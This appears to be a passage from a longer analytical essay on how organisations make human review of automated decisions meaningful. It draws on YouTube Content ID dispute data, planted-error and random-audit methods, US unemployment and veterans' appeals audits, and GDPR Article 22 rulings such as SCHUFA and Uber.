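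YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 sets out the steps for contesting a claim.

| What has happened | Who must act next | Time allowed | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims a video | Uploader | No fixed limit | The claim stands |
| The uploader disputes the claim | Claimant | 30 days | The claim lapses |
| The claimant reinstates the claim | Uploader | Not specified | The claim stands |
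| The uploader appeals | Claimant | 7 days | The claim lapses |
| The claimant schedules a legal removal | Uploader | 7 days to cancel the appeal or delete the video | The video comes down and the account gets a copyright strike |
| The uploader files a valid counter notification | Claimant | 10 business days to show that a court action has begun | The video goes back up |

Uploaders whose video is blocked can sometimes skip the first dispute and appeal immediately. In the rest of the process, the two sides take turns responding, and a side that doesn't respond on its turn loses.

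Most of this machinery sits idle. YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reported from the company's figures. Uploaders won 67.42% of the disputes, so the reversal rate was:

> 0.513% × 67.42% ≈ 0.35%

About one claim in 290 was reversed. The true share is slightly higher because uploaders also won 75% of appeals after a failed dispute. The more detailed figures for late 2023 include appeals, so they give a complete count.

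| Outcome of claims made in July–December 2023 | Number | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody challenged the claim | 1,011,862,627 | 99.58% |
| Uploader challenged it and the claim ended | 2,872,363 | 0.28% |
| Uploader challenged it without success | 1,402,315 | 0.14% |

### Winning because the other side didn't answer

YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant releases the claim or lets the 30-day deadline pass, and it doesn't publish how many successes came from each. The 67% success rate therefore doesn't show how often someone examined a dispute and found for the uploader.

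*Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots* (Berkowitz, 2022) describes a dispute that succeeded when the claimant's 30 days to respond expired. Content ID had matched 51 seconds of Berkowitz, a librarian, playing Beethoven's "Für Elise", which is long out of copyright, and the claimant had put advertisements on the video. The result was right, but nobody had to decide that it was, and a valid claim would have failed in the same way if the claimant had overlooked the message.

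A release isn't an independent judgment either, because the claimant may have admitted a mistake or may have decided that a video with 40 views isn't worth an argument. YouTube says it can't judge who owns the rights or holds a licence, so it leaves that to the two parties. The claimant therefore also decides the disputes that uploaders lose. Uploaders lost 1.4 million disputes in late 2023, nearly all because the claimant, who stood to profit from the claim, reinstated it.

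An unknown and possibly large share of the 8.7 million disputes uploaders won in 2025 therefore involved no admission of error, so that total isn't a reliable minimum for the number of wrong claims.

At the last step, almost all disputes are settled because nobody sues. A counter notification is a formal legal request to put a removed video back up. YouTube checks that each one is complete and explains the uploader's right to use the material, and it forwarded only 21.4% of those it received about removals in late 2023. Fewer than 1% of all counter notifications led to a lawsuit, or fewer than one in twenty of those forwarded. In the other forwarded cases, the video could return without a court considering who was right.

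### Why so few uploaders object

Most claims may be correct. Many people upload other people's songs, and someone who makes no money from a holiday video may not care who gets the advertising revenue. YouTube also warns uploaders before publication, so some cut out the matched section instead of disputing the claim.

But musicians with a good case can also have strong reasons not to dispute a claim. Berkowitz describes a process that can take more than two months, while YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue. If an appeal fails, the uploader can lose the video and receive a copyright strike, which stops livestreaming and earning for three months, and three strikes end the account. If several companies claim the same performance, the musician has to dispute each claim separately.

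In 2016, the violinist Claudia Schaer faced three copyright claims on one YouTube recording. She defeated two, but the third claimant refused to drop the claim, and YouTube warned her that if she contested it again and lost, she would get a strike and the video would be permanently removed. Of the uploaders who lost a first dispute in late 2023, 94% did not appeal. They may have had weak cases, or they may have thought an appeal was too risky. Uploaders who did appeal, including those who went straight to an appeal, won 54% of the time.

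YouTube interprets the low dispute rate more favorably. In late 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42% of automated claims and 0.97% of rightsholders' manual claims. YouTube attributes the lower rate for automated claims to years of tuning its software. The software may well be good, but people make manual claims on videos that it didn't match, so these are probably harder cases.

### An audit that doesn't wait for disputes

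Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, audited Content ID by privately uploading several thousand videos and recording which ones it flagged. They report a 45% rate for both over-enforcement (flagging videos it shouldn't have) and under-enforcement (missing videos it should have flagged).

These rates can't be set directly against the 0.35%. The over-enforcement rate appears to be the share of legitimate test videos that Content ID flagged, whereas the error rate is the share of its claims that are wrong. The second depends on how many of the uploads were legitimate:

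| Of 1,000 uploads | Half legitimate | One in ten legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Infringing videos flagged (55%) | 275 | 495 |
| Legitimate videos flagged (45%) | 225 | 45 |
| Share of claims that are wrong | 45% | 8.3% |

The test videos also covered particular kinds of copyrighted work, and most ordinary uploads probably give Content ID fewer chances to make a mistake. So the audit doesn't show that 45%, or even 8%, of YouTube's claims are wrong, but it does make a rate as low as 0.35% hard to believe. If the true rate were 1%, Content ID would have made 25 million wrong claims in 2025, and disputes could have corrected at most about a third of them.

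Bechtold and colleagues consider the matching technology advanced. They attribute the over-enforcement to copyright trolls, who use the system to make improper claims, and trace the problem mainly to YouTube's rules about who may use Content ID. Better matching would do little to stop these claims, because the software would find the same wrong matches to a troll's reference file more efficiently.

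### Cancelling actions that nobody confirms

YouTube's 30-day limit is an expiry rule, which cancels an action or claim unless someone confirms it by a deadline. This shifts the work to the side that wants the action to stand, which is usually fairer because a record company can assign staff to answer disputes and a violinist can't. Meta's 48-hour deadline had the reverse effect when its system closed the complaint about an AI-made image, and the person who complained lost because Meta hadn't reviewed it.

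On YouTube the rule applies only after the uploader objects, so it doesn't cover the 99.5% of claims that nobody disputes. If it applied to every claim, the 4,454 active rightsholders would have to confirm 2.5 billion claims a year. That averages about 1,500 a day each, so they would have to confirm them in bulk.

Suppose a smaller office faces the same choice. Its software refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 100 of them wrongly, and each refusal lapses after 30 days unless a caseworker confirms it. The staff have time to review 400 refusals, chosen at random, and they judge those correctly.

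| What the staff do | Wrong refusals that stand | Right refusals that lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything unread | 100 | 0 |
| Examine 400 and confirm the rest unread | 60 | 0 |
| Examine 400 and let the rest lapse | 0 | 540 |

The last option protects every claimant but also pays 540 people who don't qualify. Managers who see that cost will press staff to confirm the remaining refusals without reading them. The 60 wrong refusals would then carry a caseworker's name and look better founded than if software had acted alone. A required response can become routine, as it has for doctors who dismiss medication alerts by the dozen.

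An expiry rule therefore works best where there are few enough cases for reviewers to read them all, or where a lapse does little damage. The length of the deadline matters too. In September 2022 YouTube cut the claimant's time to answer an appeal from 30 days to 7. The change shortens the wait for uploaders with a good case but gives claimants less time to examine difficult appeals.

### Holding the effect back during an appeal

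An organisation can also suspend a decision until it has decided the appeal. A benefits office might keep paying a claimant who objects within 30 days, so that a wrong decision does no harm while someone reviews it. Continuing the payments also removes the office's reason to let appeals drag on.

YouTube holds a disputed video's advertising revenue until the dispute is resolved and then pays it to whoever wins, so neither side can spend money that may belong to the other. But a two-month delay hurts a freelance musician more than a record company. Paying the uploader a small part of the revenue during the dispute would reduce that harm, although the claimant might never get that money back if the claim was valid.

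Suspending the decision during an appeal is much more dangerous for removed posts. If an appeal put a post back up at once, everyone who had broken the rules would have a reason to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 900 of them correctly, and receives 50 appeals a day. If every author appealed, the queue would be 20 times as long, and 900 forbidden posts would go back up until reviewers reached them. A platform could accept that for, say, a copyright dispute over background music, but not for intimate images or child abuse material.

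Suspension also does nothing for people who don't appeal, and a claimant who keeps receiving benefits during an appeal may have to repay them if it fails. Some people with good cases will decline continued benefits for that reason, particularly if they have no savings. An office can reduce this problem by demanding repayment only when the appeal was plainly dishonest, but it then has to bear the cost of honest appeals that fail.

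### Reviewing cases without a request

Automatically sending cases to a reviewer, as Medicare Advantage does with rejected appeals, changes the default for everyone, but it takes a lot of labour. If a person spent one minute on each of YouTube's 2025 claims, the reviews would take about 42 million hours, or a year's work for some 23,000 people. A reviewer would need far more than a minute to decide whether a pianist's recording matches someone else's.

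Checking the reference files takes much less work than checking each claim, because one bad file can produce thousands of wrong claims. YouTube has a team that does this with automated tools and manual review. When the team finds a suspicious file, it asks the rightsholder to remove the file, cut out the problem segment or request another review. If the rightsholder doesn't respond, YouTube removes the file from Content ID. This combines review that nobody has to request with an expiry rule, and puts the burden of responding on the party that supplied the file.

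The weakness is that YouTube has to recognise which files are suspicious. Footage that many channels use legitimately may produce enough conflicting claims to be obvious, but a troll's recording of an obscure Baroque sonata might produce only a few claims a month, all against amateurs who don't object.

### Reopening similar cases

When YouTube removes a reference file, it also releases every claim based on that file, including those that nobody disputed. This offsets much of the default effect, because uploaders don't have to know that a claim was wrong or do anything about it. In one case, a news channel supplied public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID used it to claim videos from other channels and from NASA itself. Disputing those claims one by one would have left the file in place for Content ID to use in new claims.

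A single successful dispute doesn't normally have this effect. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* describes a music professor, Kaiser, who uploaded a video with old, copyright-free recordings in the background. He received a claim within three minutes, contested it and quickly got the video back. He then opened a test account and received further claims for copyright-free music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner. The Australian government's handling of Robodebt rulings had the same fault and did far more damage.

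Reopening cases in bulk can also undo correct actions. YouTube gives the example of a talk show that supplies a whole episode as its reference file, including a clip from a guest's new film. Content ID may then claim the film-maker's own upload of that clip. Removing the whole file would release that claim, but also every valid claim against people who had copied the show. Cutting only the clip from the file would release the wrong claim and keep the valid ones, provided YouTube has recorded which segment led to each claim. Without such records, an organisation can't tell which cases are similar.

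It also has to decide what should trigger the search. Since 67% of disputes succeed, many perhaps because nobody answered, reopening thousands of claims after every successful dispute would be rash. The police cartoon on Facebook gave a stronger reason to search, because nearly all the appeals had succeeded and all concerned the same image. A sensible trigger would compare a file's record with what is normal for similar files, and give more weight to an admitted error than to a missed deadline.

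But if a rule ignores missed deadlines, claimants can easily protect a bad file by letting every dispute lapse. They would lose the few claims that uploaders challenge and keep the rest. To prevent this, YouTube would have to examine some of the lapsed disputes itself and withdraw the file if the claims were wrong.

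## Making reviewers look: independent judgment, planted errors and random audits

An expiry rule can force someone to respond to every action, but that person can still confirm each one without reading it. To get reviewers to examine the actions, an organisation can ask for their judgment before showing them the machine's answer, plant known errors in their queue, or have someone recheck a random sample of decisions.

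### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The physicians who tested CORA, the literature-search assistant, answered each question alone before they saw its answer. Software can have caseworkers do the same by hiding its proposal until they have recorded a decision. They then see the proposal and can change their decision. This takes time, since caseworkers have to work through every case in full, but it records what they would have decided without the machine.

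Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this order with other ways of presenting advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to interrupt quick, habitual thinking. They had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

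| | No AI | Suggestion shown straight away | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong. But people using these designs still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI, and the total score hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the totals imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. A benefits office might accept that trade if a claimant could lose the rent money through a wrong refusal, while an unnecessary objection would only lead to a second look.

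The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is the best of them. The 30-second wait may work about as well as deciding first and is much easier to add. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, which gives a company a reason to drop them.

In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to having people record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's advice. Among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, those who had to do this agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer seems to make people defend it, so they resist good advice as well as bad.

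Reviewers can also get round the design by entering an arbitrary first answer to reveal the machine's. An organisation can check for this by looking for first answers that took two seconds, or for reviewers who nearly always switch to the machine's answer.

### Explanations and written reasons

Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an AI more because it offered an explanation, which they treated as a general sign of competence. Many designers hope instead that explanations will help reviewers spot bad suggestions. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations straight away answered correctly in only 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong. That doesn't show the explanations did harm, because no group saw the suggestions without them.

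Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's route took much less effort than solving the maze. By the same logic, a caseworker can check "the payslip of March 3 shows $2,400 and the limit is $2,000" more easily than "income too high", because it identifies the document to open.

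An organisation can also require reviewers to give reasons for their decisions. Poland's job centres required a written justification only for changing the computer's profile, which made agreeing easier. Requiring reasons for agreement as well would remove that advantage, but little direct evidence shows that it makes people check more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting among the forcing methods, but none of the three designs in the meal experiment required reasons.

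In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that having to justify a decision encourages careful thought mainly when people know about the requirement before they form an opinion, have to answer for how they decided, and don't know the views of the person they answer to. A counsellor who expects the ministry to prefer the computer's answer will probably write whatever supports that answer.

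Written reasons also turn into boilerplate. After the hundredth refusal, a caseworker will paste in "I have reviewed the file and agree". The question "Which document settles the case?" is harder to answer without opening the file, and an auditor can check the answer later.

### A second reader who works blind

In a blind second reading, someone decides the case from the same file without seeing the machine's answer or anyone else's. If the two answers differ, a third person settles the case. This prevents the blind reader from deferring to the machine, which a reviewer who decides before seeing its answer can still do afterwards.

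Suppose software refuses 10,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly, and a blind reader judges 90% of cases correctly whether or not the software did.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Blind reader disagrees | 960 | 360 | 1,320 |

The blind reader catches 360 of the 400 mistakes. But the third person gets 1,320 cases, and the software is right in 73% of them. If the third person knows which answer came from the software, they will soon notice that it is usually right and may start choosing its answer by habit. Hiding the source of each answer prevents this.

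The office also pays people to make 11,320 decisions, which defeats much of the purpose of using software. Blind reading is therefore best kept for decisions that do serious harm when wrong, or for a sample.

The example also assumes that the reader judges the cases the software gets wrong as accurately as the rest. In practice, the same cases are often hard for both. For example, when Anthropic's automated check missed a dangerous command, the company's testers caught it less often than chance would predict.

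### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rarely there. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a rough imitation of baggage screening.

| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up searching sooner. Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped images of known cancers into the ordinary workload of a breast screening clinic over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

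Some of these misses happen when people see the target but give the wrong answer by accident. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. In later work with harder images, many remained. Still, giving reviewers a few seconds to take back an approval adds almost no burden.

As software improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. With the miss rates above, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% would still reduce the wrong actions that get past review from 1.6% of all actions to 0.3%. But a catch rate measured before the improvement will be too high for the new version.

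### Planting errors in the queue

Airports deal with rare targets by inserting false ones. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software reveals that the threat was a test, so nobody searches the bag for it. If the screener misses it, the software reports the miss. The false threats make targets more common, give screeners practice, and show managers how many threats screeners catch.

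A benefits office could do the same with refusals it already knows were wrong. It would change the names and dates, put the cases back in the queue, and make sure no letter or payment could result from them. It should plant some correct refusals too, because a caseworker who overturns everything would catch every planted error.

Appeal records can't give a catch rate, but planted errors can, because the office knows exactly how many it planted:

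> catch rate ≈ planted errors caught ÷ planted errors shown

The office can then estimate how many real errors there were, including those nobody caught:

> real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ catch rate

Suppose caseworkers review 10,000 real refusals mixed with 200 planted errors. They catch 120 of the planted errors, a catch rate of 60%, and correctly overturn 210 real refusals. The office would estimate that about 350 real refusals were wrong and that 140 of those still stand. With 200 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 53% and 67%, so between about 105 and 185 wrong refusals could still stand.

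The planted errors add only 2% to the caseworkers' load. The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the caseworkers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of real ones, there were 525 wrong refusals and 315 still stand. Errors that someone has already discovered, for instance on appeal, are probably easier to catch than average, because the hardest ones were never found. Some planted errors should therefore come from random audits.

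Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. An airport screener might notice that the false gun has unnaturally sharp edges, or remember the same picture from last month. A caseworker might notice that planted claimants have no earlier correspondence, or hear from a colleague which case is today's test. The measured catch rate then goes up while real errors get through as before. To check for this, managers can compare catch rates on new and reused cases, or ask a few reviewers to guess which cases are planted. If the reviewers guess better than chance, the office needs new planted cases.

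Punishing reviewers for each planted error they miss gives them more reason to hunt for the tests instead of reading the cases. The results are more useful for judging how the queue is run than for judging individual reviewers. If everyone's catch rate falls after lunch, shorter sessions will probably help more than warning letters.

Planting errors can also change the vigilance it is meant to measure. If 1 in 1,000 real refusals is wrong and the office plants enough errors to raise their share of the queue to 2%, caseworkers will find errors much more often and may look harder, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

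### What a random sample can establish

Blind readers and planted errors help only with cases that reach a reviewer. Random audits also cover actions that nobody contested or reviewed, so they can be used to estimate the total number of errors, while counting successful appeals gives only a minimum.

Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, give further reasons not to judge the quality of decisions by appeals. Often only people whose claims failed can appeal, so hardly anyone reviews wrong approvals. Whether people appeal also depends on things unrelated to the decision's quality, such as whether they have a lawyer or, in immigration cases, whether they are in detention.

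Finding no errors in a sample is good news, but how good depends on the size of the sample. Suppose an auditor checks 300 refusals chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all refusals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For *n* cases without an error, the general rule is:

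> error rate < about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence

The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the error rate at which a sample of *n* would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. When *p* is small, the solution is very close to 3 ÷ *n*.

An office that refuses 100,000 claims could still have nearly 1,000 wrong refusals after a clean audit of 300. One error in the sample would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. After a clean audit, an auditor who notices only 60% of errors can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

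An audit that finds no errors overall can also miss a high error rate in one group. If a platform spread the 300 cases evenly over the EU's 24 languages, each language would get 12 or 13, and finding no errors in 12 cases rules out only error rates above 22%. Auditors can draw extra cases from small or risky groups, then give those cases less weight when they calculate the overall error rate.

### Random checks of denied unemployment claims

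The United States randomly audits unemployment benefit claims. States must sample denied claims every week and check at least 150 a year for each of three kinds of denial. Investigators interview people again and collect new evidence rather than just rereading the file, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a report for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. The 2023 results cover both automated and other denials.

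| Reason for denial | Denials that were wrong | Share of wrong denials the agency had already resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or earnings | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| How the job ended | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other, such as not looking for work | 12.9% | 10.5% |

Claimants won 28.7% of first-level appeals in the year to September 2023, according to Labor Department figures quoted by Solovic (2024) in *How Often Do Employees Win Unemployment Appeals?*, a blog post from Experian, which sells claims management to employers. That rate covers only appeals that an appeal body heard, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* explains. It is more than twice the error rate in the audits, as you would expect if people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The two rates aren't exactly comparable, because people can also appeal decisions other than denials.

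A comparison of two states shows how badly appeals can mislead:

| | California | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| First-level appeals that claimants won | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| Denials over past work or earnings that were wrong | 25.6% | 34.8% |

The audits provide no evidence that Georgia wrongly denies fewer claims over past earnings than California, although California looks almost three times as bad on appeals alone. The audits cover only 134 cases in California and 146 in Georgia, too few to say which state wrongly denies more of these claims. Neither row can be used to rank the states overall, because their laws differ and appeals also cover other kinds of denial.

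Georgia also shows why investigators need new evidence. Normal agency procedures could not have detected about 73% of wrong denials over past earnings in Georgia, compared with 45% across the country. An employer might have reported too little pay, for example, or classed a worker as self-employed. Rereading the file would have shown only that the agency had applied the rules correctly to the wages on file.

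The shares already resolved are low partly because investigators may reach a case before an appeal has finished, so they aren't final catch rates. But audits cover too few cases to make up the difference. Applied to all denials, the error rates imply about 161,000 wrong denials over past earnings in 2023 and 427,000 in the "other" group. Investigators checked about 15,000 cases in those two groups, so they never contacted most people who were wrongly denied.

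Even people in the sample don't always get their money. Georgia couldn't pay more than a quarter of those it had wrongly denied, probably because its rules made the denial final. Others lose out because they stopped filing weekly claims after the denial, not knowing they had to continue.

### Why quality review failed at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Random checks can also fail to improve anything. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who were refused government benefits, mostly disability benefits. For years it randomly selected some of its judges' draft decisions for a team of full-time lawyers to check. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft.

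The lawyers saw a random 5% to 10% of drafts, so researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases as in an experiment. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues did this in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often cases came back on appeal for a new decision (a remand). With so many cases, the study would probably have detected even a modest benefit.

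The Board used the same review to calculate its accuracy rate, which it reported to Congress as between 91% and 95%. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, this rate affected the Board's funding, and reviewers were extremely deferential when they counted errors. Recording an error might help a veteran but would make the Board look worse. When veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free, almost three-quarters of the cases were sent back.

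An accuracy rate of 91% or more means the lawyers found fault with at most 9% of the drafts. Even if judges had corrected all of those, at least 91% of reviewed drafts would have gone out unchanged, so the review could not have prevented most remands.

The three-quarters figure shouldn't be read as an error rate. Board officials object that a remand doesn't prove the decision was wrong, and veterans who appeal probably have stronger cases than most. But neither point explains the experimental result, because the court applied the same standards to both groups. If the lawyers had removed the errors that led to remands, the reviewed cases should have come back less often.

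Every judge knew that the lawyers might pick their next draft, which may have made them more careful with every draft, and the comparison could miss that benefit. But there is little sign of high quality in later figures. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that the court had sent back about 80% of appealed Board decisions over three years, often because the Board hadn't explained its findings adequately. GAO couldn't verify the Board's accuracy rate for two of the four years it checked.

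Since December 2024, the Board has given judges ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and has required a second official to check the accuracy calculation. Officials report that most judges agree to make the corrections. This addresses the problem of judges ignoring memos, but it doesn't help with errors the reviewers let through.

David Ames, who once ran the review and later helped study it, said the lawyers had been "producing an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". An organisation can avoid this conflict by having people outside the reviewed department calculate the error rate. It can also check whether decisions that pass review do better on appeal than unreviewed ones, as Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend.

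### Sending people the doubtful cases, and fewer of them

Reviewers have limited time, so it makes sense to send them the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. Suppose 400 of 10,000 refusals are wrong, and reviewers can check 1,000 refusals and catch 80% of the wrong ones they check.

| Cases reviewed | Wrong refusals among them | Wrong refusals caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 40 | 32 |
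| The 1,000 the software is least sure about | 240 | 192 |

The 240 is an assumption, and the real number will be lower if the software estimates its own confidence poorly. In the second row, 24% of the cases are wrong rather than 4%, so reviewers are also less likely to stop looking.

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a version of this in breast screening. Software scored the cancer risk in each mammogram, then sent most images to one radiologist and those with the highest scores to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that the new arrangement cut the number of readings by 44% and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the comparison group. The radiologists also saw the software's markings, so routing may not explain all of the improvement.

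Routing fails when the software gives a wrong decision a high confidence score. The appeal over the Al-Shifa video on Instagram, for example, never reached a person because the classifiers' score was so high. In the invented example, 160 of the 9,000 refusals that nobody reviews are wrong. A random audit of 300 of those 9,000 should find about five wrong refusals, enough to show that the software's confidence scores are misleading.

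Caseload limits address the pressure to rush. In 2013 the US Social Security Administration capped its judges at 960 decisions a year, or about four per working day, according to Ho, Marcus and Ray. Its roughly 1,500 judges completed about 500 cases each in 2018, so the cap restrains only the fastest. One judge told government auditors that quality decreases when productivity increases.

Slower review also harms people. Veterans waited seven years on average for an outcome in a disputed claim, and in one quarter of 2016, 7% of the cases counted as resolved were closed because the veteran had died. A cap without more staff or fewer cases would make these waits longer.

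A minimum time per case is cheaper, and the 30-second wait in the meal experiment suggests it could help, but a reviewer can let the time pass without examining the case. Planted errors offer a better way to set the daily caseload limit. An office can increase the caseload until the share of planted errors that reviewers catch starts to fall, then return to the last level before the drop.

### When auditors share the system's mistakes

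All of these designs rely on someone who knows the right decision. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform's auditors usually share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they check. If the rulebook is wrong, a blind second reader will make the same mistake, and whoever plants errors won't think to plant that one.

Robodebt could have passed such an audit, because the mistake was in the department's own instructions. An auditor who checked 300 debts against those instructions might have found no errors and concluded with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1%. That confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for the auditor using the wrong standard.

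Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a more varied group of evaluators, including test cases designed to expose mistakes, and regularly adding new cases. New cases matter because developers may adjust the software until it does well on the cases they know auditors will use. These measures only reduce the problem.

Outsiders are less likely to share the organisation's habits, but they may know less about the work, and staff may ignore criticism from people who have never handled their caseload. As a compromise, the organisation could keep expert auditors for most of the sample and give a small part to outsiders, such as welfare lawyers, who would judge the cases by the law instead of the internal guidance. Disagreements between the two groups would show where the guidance might be wrong. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, researchers could see how lenient the reviewers were only because an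 outside court had judged some of the same cases.

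## What the law counts as human review

Courts and regulators also have to judge whether a reviewer really examined a decision. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), this matters in two ways in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and therefore subject to special rules. Where those rules apply, human review is also one of the protections a person can demand.

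Organisations therefore have a reason to exaggerate their staff's role in decisions. A bank that lets software reject loan applicants must give those applicants certain protections. Those protections no longer apply if the bank can show that an employee decides each case.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble mentions recruitment without human intervention and automatic refusals of online credit applications. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing.

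Software may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises automated decisions, that law must set out suitable protections. A claimant refused by a benefits office's software may therefore have different rights from a customer refused by a bank's software.

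Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a company can't escape it by having someone click "approve", because human involvement must be more than "a token review". A person who intervenes after a complaint must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", according to European guidance quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

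Reviewers may need more than formal authority to override the software. In 2019 the ICO wrote that they must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Poland's job centres, where counsellors had to justify every change to a computed profile, would have struggled to meet that condition.

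### When a credit score is already the decision

A lender turned down a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. It disclosed her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

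A court in Wiesbaden saw a gap in this argument, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). OQ would have a right to an explanation of the scoring but couldn't get it from SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the scoring because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA did it.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision. National Law Review reported that this applies if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Having a loan officer at the end of the process is therefore not enough to show that a human made the decision. The Court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorises such scoring.

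The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". It relied on the Wiesbaden court's statement that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan (Verfassungsblog, 2023). But a high rate of agreement can also come from careful staff, as with approvals of a coding agent's commands. A lender that does check every score would need other evidence to prove it.

A second ruling, in February 2025, also helped people who want to contest a score. The Court of Justice held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, Rijo reports. Organisations that claim trade secrecy must put that claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. Better explanations could also lead people to appeal more selectively.

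### Uber's symbolic reviewers

In the Uber case, the company deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost the drivers a significant part of their income. Uber said its own staff had reviewed the software's decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes the lack of personal contact, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber called the decisions final and ruled out reactivation.

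A lower court had accepted Uber's account of human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, ruling that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated, so Article 22 applied. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

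The ruling shows that a court will not simply accept a company's description of its process. But the judges assessed the cases of a few drivers who had already lost their accounts, not how often Uber's staff caught mistakes.

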